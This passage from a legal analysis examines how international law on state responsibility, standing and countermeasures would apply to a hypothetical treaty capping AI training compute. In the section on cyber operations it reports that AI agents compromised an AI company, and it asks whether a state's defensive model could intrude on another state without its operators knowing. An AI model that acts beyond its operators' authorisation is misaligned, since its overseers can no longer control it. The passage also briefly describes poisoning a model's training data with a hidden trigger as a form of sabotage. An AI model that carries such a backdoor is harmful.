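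An AI treaty also differs from the Genocide Convention. The Court has held that parties to that convention have no interests of their own, only a common one, whereas States would join a compute cap partly out of self-interest. When weights leak and criminals use them, there will usually be a State B with a strong motive to sue, so there is less reason to worry that nobody could complain. That worry is much more serious while the model is still in training and hasn't hurt anyone. A court that wanted to confine the Rohingya judgment to humanitarian treaties would have to explain who could object at that stage.

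One environmental case suggests that the principle extends beyond humanitarian treaties. In 2014, Australia won a judgment against Japan over Antarctic whaling without relying on any injury of its own. But Japan didn't contest Australia's standing, so the Court never ruled on it.

### Standing is not jurisdiction

A state with a right to complain may still have no court that can hear it, because a court needs the consent of both sides. States often consent by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. The Gambia could sue Myanmar there because Article IX of the Genocide Convention is such a clause and neither state had opted out of it. *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) therefore has separate headings for the Court's jurisdiction to order reparation and The Gambia's standing to request it.

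The International Court of Justice needs the consent of the states involved to hear a case, however important the rule broken. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda over its military activities in Congo, accusing it of genocide among other violations. Rwanda had made a reservation excluding Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes under that treaty. The Court held in 2006 that it had no jurisdiction, even though states owe the obligation not to commit genocide to all other states (erga omnes) and may never depart from it.

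In *East Timor* (1995), the International Court of Justice could not decide Portugal's case against Australia because a third state, Indonesia, had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Indonesia had occupied East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, and Australia had made a treaty with Indonesia about the oil and gas under the sea nearby. The Court accepted that the right of peoples to self-determination is a right erga omnes, but it could not judge Australia without first deciding whether Indonesia had acted lawfully.

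The same obstacle could arise in a case about AI. Suppose State D knowingly lent Helix the chips for its illegal run. State D has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, but State A has not. State C might want to sue State D for assisting the breach. The Court would first have to rule that State A had breached the treaty, so it would probably refuse to hear the case.

If the invented treaty has no clause on disputes, States B and C can still write letters, negotiate and put pressure on State A, but they may never get a judgment. If it has one, it helps to have many potential claimants, because some may be unable to sue. Myanmar argued that Bangladesh could not sue because of its reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention, but the International Court of Justice held that The Gambia could sue regardless. If State B had opted out of the disputes clause in the AI treaty, State C might be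 the only one of the two able to take State A to court.

### Giving notice and keeping the claim alive

A state has to notify the responsible state of its claim before pressing it. Article 43 doesn't require the notice to be in writing. The claimant may specify what would end the breach and what form reparation should take. State A doesn't have to accept State B's demands, since the law determines what it owes, but knowing what would satisfy State B may help the two settle.

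Courts have sometimes accepted informal or late notice of a claim. Nauru's leaders raised their complaint about phosphate mining in speeches and meetings with Australian officials, but Nauru didn't formally dispute Australia's position in writing until 1983 or sue until 1989. The International Court of Justice still allowed the claim to proceed.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those states had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Court dismissed all three in 2016. It found that no dispute had existed when the cases were filed, because the respondents couldn't have known that the Marshall Islands was accusing them of a breach. The president's casting vote decided the British case. The Gambia, by contrast, sent Myanmar a diplomatic note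 a month before suing. State C should likewise send State A a letter that names Helix, the treaty article and the conduct it objects to.

Article 44 adds two conditions that apply mainly when a state claims for its citizens or companies. One is that the claiming state must generally be the victim's own. A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, which is why Belgium lost *Barcelona Traction*. If one of the robbed banks is incorporated in State B but belongs to investors in State C, State B still holds the claim for the bank's losses. Under the 2022 judgment, this rule doesn't stop a state from suing over a common interest, as The Gambia did.

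The other condition is that the victims must first have tried any effective remedy in the responsible state's courts. State A might therefore tell the banks to sue Helix there. They wouldn't have to if State A's law gave them no realistic chance, for example because it granted Helix immunity. The Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection also exempt victims who had no relevant connection with the responsible state when the injury occurred. This exemption should cover the banks, because they did no business with Helix.

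A state can also lose its claim under Article 45, by waiving it or by acting as if it had dropped it. A waiver must be clear, but a carelessly worded demand can amount to one. Russia repeatedly asked the Ottoman Empire for the principal of a debt without mentioning interest, and after the Ottomans paid the principal, a tribunal held in 1912 that Russia had given up the interest. If State B's first letter asks only for $250 million, it could lose its claim to anything more. There is no fixed deadline, and one claim survived for 31 years because the claimant had given notice at once. But a long silence is risky, especially if State A loses evidence in the meantime.

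Suppose State B accepts $180 million and signs a full settlement. If State B is the only injured state, the settlement may end all claims for reparation, including any that State C wanted to bring on State B's behalf. If State C is injured too, State A needs a settlement with both. In either case, State C can still demand that State A obey the cap. The settlement might be invalid if State A lied to get it, for example by hiding tests showing that the model could break into banks.

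### Duties owed to everyone

All of this assumes that the claimant is a party to the AI treaty. A state outside it could rely only on a duty that State A owes to the international community as a whole, under Article 48(1)(b). No such duty limits the size of training runs. Some existing duties of this kind would cover acts carried out with AI. For example, if a government used a model to help plan a genocide, any state could invoke its responsibility, but this would also be true if the government had not used AI.

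No international court has yet found that states have a general duty to restrain AI developers. If Druzin and colleagues are right that states must already regulate AI that could wipe out humanity, states presumably owe that duty to the whole world. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court treated states' duties to protect the climate as erga omnes, and an AI catastrophe would also cross borders. But calling a duty erga omnes only identifies who may complain about a breach, so the duty itself would need another legal basis.

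The law on these obligations may soon become clearer. In 2001 the International Law Commission declined to list them, because it thought a list would have limited value and the category would change over time. On 30 July 2026 the Commission added "Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law" to its programme and appointed Masahiko Asada, a Japanese specialist in arms control law, as special rapporteur. Its annual session ended the same day, so the members can't debate a first report from him before 2027. The members also face election that year, and Asada would have to keep his seat to finish the work.

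Asada's title suggests that the project will cover which duties qualify and what follows from breaking them, but it doesn't show how much attention obligations erga omnes partes will get. If he concentrates on duties owed to the whole world, his work may be of little help to State C, whose claim comes from a treaty.

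## Countermeasures by an injured state

If State A has refused all of State B's demands and no court can hear the case, it is largely up to State B to put pressure on State A, unless the UN Security Council steps in.

State B may respond with unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as recalling its ambassador, ending voluntary aid or leaving a research partnership that it never promised to continue. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it needs no legal excuse. A countermeasure does break an obligation, for example when State B stops performing a treaty with State A. Article 22 of the ILC Articles excuses the countermeasure because it responds to State A's earlier wrong, and Articles 49 to 53 set out the conditions. *Countermeasures*, a compilation of the International Law Commission's commentary on these articles and later decisions that cite them, warns that self-help is open to abuse,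 especially between unequal states.

Many Commission members from developing countries shared the fear that strong states would use countermeasures to bully weak ones, with little risk of a response in kind. The opposite problem could arise in the Helix case. If State B makes no chips and holds none of State A's money, it may have a right to take countermeasures but no means of doing so.

### Refusing to sell chips

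A state that produces advanced AI chips has no general duty to sell them. If State B never promised chips to State A, stopping sales is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, and State B can do it without a prior breach by State A and without first making a demand. If State B promised State A 20,000 chips a year in a treaty, stopping sales breaks the treaty, and State B has to justify it as a countermeasure.

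The United States tightened its chip controls on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a datacenter that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold applies worldwide and is about the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Datacenters that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

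In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the US government says it wants to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. It cites national security and doesn't accuse any state of breaking an obligation. If the United States owes nobody these chips, it doesn't need to make that accusation. Ten months earlier, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had loosened US policy by replacing a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China with case-by-case review.

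China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Governments often use that word for any retaliation. A Chinese response would be a countermeasure in the legal sense only if it broke an obligation to the United States, and it would be lawful only if the United States had broken one first. If China instead stopped selling a mineral it had never promised to supply, that would be retorsion.

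Trade law complicates a refusal to sell. Under Article XI of the GATT, the World Trade Organization's main agreement on goods, members generally may not restrict exports to each other, whether by quota or licence. A member that bans chip sales to another therefore usually has to rely on the security exception in Article XXI. The United States maintains that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies, but a WTO panel held in 2019 that panels can review that judgment. In 2022, China filed a WTO complaint about earlier American chip controls.

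State B might instead defend its ban as a countermeasure in response to the breach of the AI treaty. That is risky if both states are WTO members. A member needs the WTO's permission before suspending trade obligations over another member's breach of WTO rules, and it is unsettled whether a breach of some other treaty can excuse a breach of WTO rules. The European Communities called this a difficult question in 2005.

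### An airline and a river

The modern conditions owe a great deal to two disputes, one about flights to Paris and the other about dams on the Danube.

The United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978) reprints the award in the first dispute. Pan American wanted to fly from the American west coast to Paris through London, where passengers would change from a Boeing 747 to a smaller plane. France thought its 1946 agreement with the United States didn't allow the change. On 3 May 1978, French police surrounded a Pan American plane at Orly airport and sent it back to London with the passengers still on board.

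The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On 31 May it also ordered a ban on Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris, to run from 12 July for as long as France kept the Pan American service out. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, so the ban never took effect.

The arbitrators decided by two votes to one that Pan American was entitled to change planes in London. They also advised, in an opinion that did not bind the parties, that the United States had been entitled to order its ban. The ban would have cost the French airline rather more than France's action cost Pan American. But the arbitrators thought it wasn't enough to compare the two airlines' losses. The United States had similar agreements with many other countries, so the French position raised a question of principle for all of American aviation policy. The arbitrators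 therefore concluded that the ban was not "clearly disproportionate".

The second dispute began with a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared environmental damage. Czechoslovakia had nearly finished its own part, so it built a substitute dam on its own territory, and in October 1992 it diverted 80 to 90 percent of the river's water. Slovakia took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up.

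In *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice found both sides in breach and told them to carry out the treaty, taking account of what had changed since 1989. Hungary had no right to abandon the work, but Czechoslovakia's diversion of the shared river wasn't a lawful countermeasure, because it took control of the river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. The American ban on Air France would have withdrawn a benefit much like the one France had withheld from Pan American, whereas Czechoslovakia took water that Hungary was entitled to whether or not anyone built a dam.

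### When State B may act, and against whom

State B may take countermeasures only if State A has actually committed a breach. An honest mistake is no defence because, in the Commission's view, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If there was no breach, State B's countermeasure is itself a wrongful act, and State B must end it and make reparation to State A.

A state could easily make such a mistake about AI training. State B might infer from a datacenter's power use that Helix had exceeded the cap when Helix was training several small models. It might also be right that Helix exceeded the cap but wrong that the ministry ordered the run. If the ministry had only ignored two warnings, State B would have to base its countermeasure on State A's own carelessness, which might not justify as strong a response.

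Preparing to breach a treaty isn't enough to justify countermeasures. In the Danube case, the Court treated building the substitute dam as preparation and only diverting the water as wrongful. By the same reasoning, State B has to wait while Helix is only buying chips or assembling a dataset.

Under Article 49, State B may take countermeasures only to make State A stop its breach and repair the damage, not to punish it. State B may still use them to obtain compensation after the breach has ended, because otherwise a state could avoid countermeasures by finishing its breach quickly. If State A had stopped and paid the $250 million but refused to apologise, State B would find a countermeasure very hard to defend. If State B's ministers publicly promote a chip ban as a chance for their own developers to overtake Helix, State A will quote them as evidence that the ban had an improper aim.

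State B may direct its countermeasure only at State A. A note to the Arbitral Tribunal's *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) gives the example of the *Cysne*, a Portuguese ship. Germany claimed that Britain had broken the wartime rules on contraband, extended its own contraband list in response, and sank the *Cysne* for carrying goods on the extended list. The tribunal in the *Cysne* case found against Germany because Portugal had done nothing wrong. But if State B suspends a trade agreement with State A and a supplier in State D goes bankrupt as a side effect, State D can't complain unless State B has infringed one of State D's rights.

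Finally, State B must, as far as possible, choose a countermeasure it can undo. It can unfreeze an account or restart deliveries, but it can't restore a deleted model if Helix kept no copy. A countermeasure only interrupts State B's performance of its own obligation, which remains in force. Suspending a treaty under the law of treaties, by contrast, sets aside the obligation itself and requires a material breach. The reversibility requirement isn't absolute, but where two lawful measures would work, State B should pick the reversible one.

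### What State B may not do at all

Article 50 lists several obligations that a state may not breach as a countermeasure. The most important is the ban on threatening or using force. In 2000, Surinamese patrol boats ordered an oil rig licensed by Guyana to leave disputed waters. Suriname later argued that this was a countermeasure against Guyana. The arbitrators held in 2007 that Suriname had threatened force, and that no countermeasure may involve force.

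State B also may not suspend obligations that protect fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules that forbid reprisals against protected people, or other peremptory norms (rules from which no state may depart). In practice, State B therefore has to find out who depends on Helix's systems. In 1997, a UN human rights committee distinguished pressing a government's leaders to obey the law from inflicting suffering on the country's most vulnerable people. Shutting down the software that hospitals use to dispense drugs might raise this concern, but cutting off a chatbot would not.

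The other two exclusions protect communication between the two governments. State B must respect the inviolability of State A's diplomats, embassies and documents, so it can't search the embassy's computers for the ministry's order to Helix. It must also comply with any dispute settlement procedure that binds both states. If the AI treaty provides for arbitration, State B can't suspend that clause as a countermeasure.

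### How much pressure is proportionate

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights are at stake. There is no formula for this. State B's extra loss of $250 million is a natural starting point, but the *Air Services* arbitrators and the Court both considered more than quantities. State B can also cite a ministry's deliberate evasion of inspection, which threatens the whole treaty. State A's rights count too, as Hungary's did.

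The proportionality test may have become slightly stricter since 1978, when the arbitrators asked only whether the American ban was clearly disproportionate. The Commission worded Article 51 positively because it thought a negative test would allow too much latitude.

Proportionality limits State B even when no milder measure would work. Suppose State A loses $250 million in trade without changing its conduct, and only cutting its banks off from international payments would make it comply. State B still may not cut them off if doing so is far out of proportion to the injury. It may therefore have no lawful countermeasure that works. But without this limit, the more stubborn a government was, the harsher the measures it would face, even over a minor breach.

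### Warnings, court cases and the end of the measure

Before taking countermeasures, State B must call on State A to comply, notify it of the decision to take them, and offer to negotiate. Under Article 52, State B may skip the notice and the offer when it needs to take urgent measures to preserve its rights. For example, Helix could empty its foreign accounts in minutes if State B announced a freeze in advance, so State B may freeze them first. State B must still have demanded that State A stop and repair the breach, though one earlier letter may be enough.

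State B can take countermeasures while talks continue. In *Air Services*, France argued that the United States should have exhausted negotiations first. The arbitrators thought it would be unrealistic to forbid countermeasures during negotiations, especially when the state taking them was offering a faster way to settle the dispute. They warned that retaliation invites more retaliation and wrote that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

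Under Article 52, State B must suspend its countermeasures if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a tribunal that can make binding decisions. The tribunal can then protect State B with interim orders, so State B has less need to protect itself. If Helix were still training, State B could continue its countermeasures after filing its case, although a tribunal might order State B to stop them. State B could also resume suspended countermeasures if State A ignored the tribunal's orders or refused to take part.

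Article 53 requires State B to end its countermeasures as soon as State A has complied. In a 2008 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, relied on this article and read it as allowing countermeasures to continue until the other side has complied in full. If State A takes down the download page but pays nothing, State B can continue its countermeasures, though it should probably scale them back because State A has less left to do.

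### Withholding data and chips

Suppose States A and B have a treaty requiring them to exchange technical data on cyberattacks every day. State B could suspend its side of the exchange. This would be among the easiest countermeasures to justify, because it is mild, related to the dispute and simple to reverse. Resuming the exchange wouldn't undo every effect of the suspension, since a warning about last month's attack is of little use today, but the Commission accepts that some effects will last. If the AI treaty itself required all its parties to exchange this data, State B would have to keep supplying State C.

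State B might still decide against taking countermeasures. It needs State A's help to find out who downloaded the weights, and State A could respond by withholding its own data.

Withholding the 20,000 promised chips would put more pressure on State A. It is also clearly connected to the breach, because State A could use the chips for another illegal run. State B can deliver them later, although chips lose value quickly and State A might no longer want them after a year's delay. State B would do best to store this year's chips and offer to release them when State A lets inspectors in. Selling them to someone else and cancelling the treaty would look like punishment.

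The chips might also come from a private manufacturer under a contract with Helix. State B's government then has no treaty obligation to deliver them, so forbidding the export is retorsion unless it breaches trade law. Helix might sue the manufacturer, but the contract and national law would govern that claim.

### Freezing Helix's assets

Helix keeps $300 million in State B's banks. A freeze would stop the money from leaving and give State A, as majority shareholder, a reason to settle. The Commission mentions temporary asset freezes as a possible urgent measure. Confiscating the money and handing it to the robbed banks would be much harder to justify, because State B couldn't easily undo it. Confiscation would be easier to justify if a court had already fixed the compensation and State A refused to pay. After the *Corfu Channel* judgment, Britain was apparently prepared to confiscate Albanian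 property because Albania hadn't paid, but couldn't find any.

The main difficulty is that Helix is a company, and State B's complaint is against State A. Attributing Helix's conduct to State A doesn't make Helix's bank accounts State A's property. Article 22 excuses State B only for breaking obligations it owes to State A. If an investment treaty gives Helix rights of its own against State B, Article 22 may not excuse State B for violating them.

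Mexico believed that the United States was keeping Mexican sugar out in breach of NAFTA, the trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States. In 2002 Mexico put a 20 percent tax on soft drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar. The tax fell heavily on American companies that made or sold corn syrup in Mexico. Several of them brought arbitration claims under NAFTA's investment rules, and Mexico answered that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States.

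The tribunal in *Archer Daniels Midland* rejected Mexico's countermeasures defence in 2007. It found that Mexico had not introduced the tax to make the United States comply, and that other measures could have served that aim without harming protected investments. The tribunal did not think that the investors had substantive rights separate from those of their government, so on its view a better designed measure might have succeeded.

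In 2008 the tribunal in *Corn Products* was stricter, holding that NAFTA did give investors their own rights. A countermeasure against the United States could damage a company's interests, for example by reducing its sales, but could not take away its rights. The tribunal added that Mexico had to prove an earlier American breach. It also said it had no jurisdiction to decide whether there had been one, because the United States was not a party to the case.

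The *Corn Products* reasoning could lead to the absurd result that State B has to compensate Helix for the freeze even though the freeze is a valid countermeasure against State A. An arbitral tribunal hearing Helix's claim might also refuse to decide whether State A had broken the AI treaty, which would leave State B unable to prove its defence.

State B would point to the ministry's instruction, an argument Mexico lacked because the corn syrup companies weren't carrying out American orders. Investment tribunals have often asked whether a state-owned claimant was acting as its government's agent, and have doubted its right to sue if it was. Helix would reply that it keeps the $300 million in State B for ordinary business unrelated to the illegal run, and a tribunal might well agree. If private investors own nearly half of Helix's shares, some of them may have treaty claims too.

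State B could avoid much of this by freezing the ministry's accounts. It would then have to deal with State A's immunity, which protects much state property from foreign courts. But State B owes that immunity to State A, so State B could at least try to justify breaching it as a countermeasure.

### Halting the training run

A cyber operation that stopped Helix's training would go straight to the breach. State B would first want to know whether it needs an excuse. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, describes three groups of states:

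- France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems in another violates its sovereignty.
- Most Western states require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government functions.
- Britain doesn't accept a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace and relies on the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. The United States has avoided a clear position.

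The first group would consider halting the run unlawful, and the second probably would too, since the datacenter would stop performing its function. Even on the British view, forcing a government to abandon its programme might be coercive. State B should therefore assume it needs to justify the operation as a countermeasure.

Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, discusses the ransomware attacks that crippled Costa Rica's customs, payroll and health systems in 2022. She argues that if a state was responsible, Costa Rica could have disabled the servers that launched the attacks as a countermeasure. She finds that the ordinary conditions for countermeasures apply online and are flexible enough to allow rapid and covert responses.

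Whether State B's countermeasure was reversible would depend heavily on the method. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so if State B cut off the chips and left the saved copies intact, Helix could resume training after an inspection, which is all the treaty requires. Corrupting the training data would be much harder to defend as reversible. Kurosaki points out that a model trained on poisoned data may behave normally until a particular trigger appears, so Helix might not discover the damage for years.

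Helix might also be using rented machines in State D, and State A's breach wouldn't excuse State B for intruding there. The risk of such an intrusion is greater if State B uses AI agents. In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem recalls that OpenAI agents compromised the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. She asks what would follow if a state's defensive model intruded on another state without its operators' knowledge. If State B's agents did this to State D, State B could not justify it by citing State A's breach.

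The hardest condition for State B to meet is probably that it must be an injured state while the run is still under way. During the run, it is injured only if the cap is an interdependent obligation. The thefts later make it specially affected, but by then the run has ended and can no longer be halted. State B could still disable Helix's download page, which would be a smaller operation with a better legal basis.

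### Striking the datacenter

Bombing the datacenter can't be a countermeasure, however serious State A's breach, because Article 50 rules out force. This holds even if the building is empty or the model inside is illegal. A cyber operation that destroyed the machines by making the cooling system fail might also count as force, because it would do the same kind of damage as a small bomb.

To use force lawfully, State B would need State A's consent (which a treaty might give in advance), authorisation from the UN Security Council, or a right of self-defence. Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter (not the ILC article with the same number) requires an armed attack, though many states accept that the attack may be imminent rather than under way. Criminals who steal $400 million from banks do State B serious harm, but the theft isn't an armed attack, and State A didn't send them. A government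 that used Helix's model to wreck State B's air traffic control and crash aircraft, however, could be committing an armed attack.

### Sabotage before any breach

Rivals who expect a dangerous AI project to succeed may act before it breaks a treaty, and some strategists think the threat of such action already restrains the AI powers. These rivals might try three legal justifications for acting early.

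A state may take countermeasures only in response to another state's unlawful act, and developing powerful AI is not in itself unlawful. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI development by corrupting its data. They conclude that China's research is in most cases not an unlawful intervention in American affairs, so the United States would usually have no grounds for a countermeasure. They also think it extremely unlikely that AI development could amount to an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence as a justification.

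The third justification, necessity, seems more promising because it requires no earlier wrong, but State B would have to meet the same strict test under Article 25 as a government that pleaded necessity for exceeding the cap, including a grave and imminent peril. Hungary tried this plea in the Danube case, arguing that the dams threatened wildlife and Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that the environment could be an essential interest, but it found the dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them. Hungary had also helped bring the situation about.

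The Court said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already clear that the peril is certain and inevitable. People convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone might think it meets this test, but they would have to prove that to judges. Druzin and colleagues rely only on a probability above zero, which is far from certainty. A state that was racing to build the same kind of AI would also have contributed to the peril.

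Necessity is much more plausible once a system is causing harm. Suppose Helix's model were shutting down power grids in State B, State B couldn't reach anyone in State A, and disabling one server would stop it. State B could make a strong case for disabling the server, even if nobody yet knew whether the ministry was to blame. It still couldn't use necessity to justify bombing the datacenter, because under Article 26 necessity can't excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression.

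Would-be saboteurs may do better to argue that some sabotage needs no justification. Corn and Jensen find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful as such, and they think a carefully designed operation could stay below the thresholds for both force and coercive intervention. Many states would disagree. The African Union's position alone represents 55 states, and Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards treating any unauthorised access as a violation. He also sees a tension in the American position, because the United States wants to protect its models from theft and tampering but hasn't clearly accepted the rule that would make such intrusions unlawful. Unless an intrusion against an American developer breached international law, the United States would have no right to take countermeasures.

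A treaty with a compute cap would change when a rival could justify interfering with a training run. If State A trained a model above the cap without inspection, an injured state could cite that breach and might lawfully interrupt the run. The treaty would also protect State A if it followed the inspection procedure. Once inspectors had examined Helix's run, a rival who sabotaged it would be attacking something the treaty expressly allowed.

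## Countermeasures by states that are not injured

State B may be entitled to take countermeasures but lack the means to do so. State C could be better placed. Suppose it has a treaty that gives State A's airline landing rights, and a cyber unit that could take down Helix's download page. Even if State C isn't injured, it is free to use retorsion. Whether it may also break the airline treaty is one of the most disputed questions in the law of state responsibility.

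### What Article 54 leaves open

Article 49 gives "an injured State" the right to take countermeasures. Article 54 adds that this does not prejudice the right of the states covered by Article 48 to take "lawful measures" to end the breach and obtain reparation for its victims. It doesn't say whether these include countermeasures, because the International Law Commission chose the phrase "lawful measures" to avoid taking a side.

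A 2000 draft by the Commission went further. It would have let states take countermeasures over breaches of obligations owed to them in common, but if a state had been injured, the others could act only at its request. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others*, count at least 35 states that commented on the idea in the UN General Assembly's legal committee. Six supported it (the five Nordic countries and Mongolia), 13 opposed it and 10 were cautious. These totals depend on how one interprets the states' comments. Dias lists Japan, Jordan, Poland and Russia as hesitant, while Jackson and Paddeu count all four as opponents.

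In 2001 the Commission concluded that practice was "sparse" and that states had no clearly recognised right to take such countermeasures. It dropped the draft provision and left the matter to later development of the law. Jackson and Paddeu suggest that it may also have wanted to protect the rest of the text, since governments already had to accept Article 48, which was new.

The International Court of Justice has come close to ruling on this question once. In 1986 it held that Nicaragua's alleged acts against El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by those three states, not by the United States. Some lawyers read this as a general ban on countermeasures by states that are not injured. Dias thinks the Court may have meant only that the United States hadn't met the conditions in that case.

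### Enforcers and bullies

Some breaches, such as a government's genocide against its own people, may injure no other state. If only injured states may take countermeasures, no state could take them in response to such a breach. Other breaches injure a state too weak to respond. A small economy has few foreign assets to freeze, and Ireland has noted that some victims of cyber operations lack the technology to respond alone. Allies may use force to defend a state against an armed attack, so it seems odd that they can't suspend an airline treaty to help it against a less serious breach.

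Most objections concern who would use the power. Here too, strong states could bully weak ones, and nobody would oblige the strong ones to act consistently. The scholar Martti Koskenniemi warned in 2002 that they could choose which violations to respond to and so create "a world order of their liking". Israel argued in 2000 that such measures would set up a destabilising parallel to existing mechanisms for dealing with serious breaches. The combined response would also be hard to keep proportionate if 30 governments each designed their own measures.

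Few states have the chips or the hackers to put real pressure on State A, and several of those states are competing with it in AI. The government of a rival developer has a motive to conclude that State A has broken the cap.

### What states have done

Customary law depends on both practice and legal belief, and there is plenty of practice. After Poland's government imposed martial law in 1981, the United States suspended the landing rights of the Soviet airline Aeroflot. The United States and five European countries also suspended the landing rights of the Polish airline LOT, ignoring the notice procedures in their treaties. In 1982 the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with Argentina at Britain's request, after Argentina took control of part of the Falkland Islands. In 2001 the International Law Commission knew of these cases and several others.

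Dias lists seven later episodes that scholars or governments have cited. They include measures against Libya and Syria in 2011, the Saudi and Emirati blockade of Qatar in 2017, and the EU's ban on Belarusian airlines after Belarus diverted a passenger plane in 2021. The largest is the response to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU and G7 countries, Australia, Norway, South Korea, Singapore and others froze assets, restricted trade and closed their airspace.

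It is much harder to show that these governments believed they had a right to take countermeasures, because many of the measures may not have broken any obligation. Syria, Libya and Belarus were outside the World Trade Organization, so a trade ban against them could be mere retorsion. Some governments think that a foreign state's immunity protects its property only from courts, so on their view a freeze ordered by ministers needs no excuse.

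Even when governments clearly breached a treaty, they often gave a reason other than countermeasures. In 1998 Britain grounded Yugoslav flights over the conflict in Kosovo without the year's notice that its treaty required. It said President Milošević had "forfeited the right" to notice on moral and political grounds, which isn't a legal justification. When the United States suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023, it relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground from the law of treaties.

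Some scholars infer the legal belief from the practice because they see no other explanation for it. Jackson and Paddeu are doubtful, since a government may have thought its measure lawful for some other reason or risked acting unlawfully. They also note that the practice is still mostly Western.

A few statements about Russia are more explicit. In a 2022 paper, the EU's diplomatic service concluded that the EU's sanctions were lawful countermeasures in the general interest. An Italian regional court called them "real countermeasures" the same year. In 2023 EU governments added a passage to the sanctions that justified them by citing Russia's continuing violation of the ban on force, but did not use the word "countermeasures".

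### Russia's frozen assets

Confiscating Russia's frozen central bank reserves could set a clearer precedent, because confiscation is harder to explain away than a freeze. Jackson and Paddeu report that the governments considering confiscation accepted that they would have to justify it as a countermeasure.

In an August 2026 letter, EU foreign ministers revived the idea of seizing frozen Russian assets and acknowledged that no member state should bear undue financial risk (Blackburn, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*, 2026). In September the European Commission resumed work on ways to seize the assets (The Insider, *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion*, 2026). One option was to create a new entity to hold about €200 billion, most of which is now at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository.

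That month, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) reported that Russia's central bank is contesting an EU regulation that stops it from recovering the money. According to Sputnik's *Investors Doubt EU's Commitment to Rule of Law Over Frozen Russian Assets* (2026), Euroclear's chief executive said in November that the push to use the assets had made investors doubt the EU's commitment to the rule of law.

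For now the Russian assets remain frozen, which fits the requirement that countermeasures be reversible as far as possible. Giving the money to Ukraine would be much harder to undo. An EU decision to transfer it would therefore be strong evidence that governments claim a right to take countermeasures on behalf of other states, though the transfer might still exceed that right.

American officials have reportedly suggested that allies who paid for Ukraine's defence and kept its economy going were themselves "specially affected", and so injured. State C could similarly spend $20 million helping State B's banks recover and then claim that it was injured too. A court would probably be wary of this argument, because it would let any state acquire the right to take countermeasures by volunteering to help.

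### What governments say about cyber operations

In 2019 Estonia's president argued that states which are not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation. Other governments have since taken positions in their statements on how international law applies online. By May 2024, the statements that Dias and Jackson and Paddeu discuss divided as follows:

| Position | Governments |
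|---|---|
| In favour (4) | Estonia (2019 and 2021), Poland (2022), Ireland (2023), Costa Rica (2023) |
| Against (2) | France (2019), Canada (2022) |
| Open or undecided (3) | New Zealand (2020), United Kingdom (2022), Denmark (2023) |

Support from nine governments is not enough to create a customary rule for all states. Outside the cyber debate, Italy expressed support in 2022, but Dias finds that Russia, China, Iran and Brazil have kept objecting. The United States and Britain regularly impose sanctions, but by early 2024 neither had clearly endorsed a right for uninjured states to take countermeasures. Dias concludes that the evidence is still insufficient, although she thinks the law is moving towards allowing these countermeasures. Jackson and Paddeu say only that the law remains uncertain.

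State C has even less support than the table suggests. Ireland and Poland both emphasised breaches of peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression. A cap on computing power is an ordinary treaty obligation, so a government that would support countermeasures against an invasion may not support them over an uninspected training run.

### Three ways State C could get involved

Governments use the phrase "collective countermeasures" for quite different things. Jackson and Paddeu separate several forms of cooperation, and three matter most here:

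- State C suspends State A's landing rights on its own account, because State A broke a promise that it owed to every party. This is a countermeasure in the general interest.
- State B takes down Helix's download page, and State C supplies training or software. This is assistance with State B's countermeasure.
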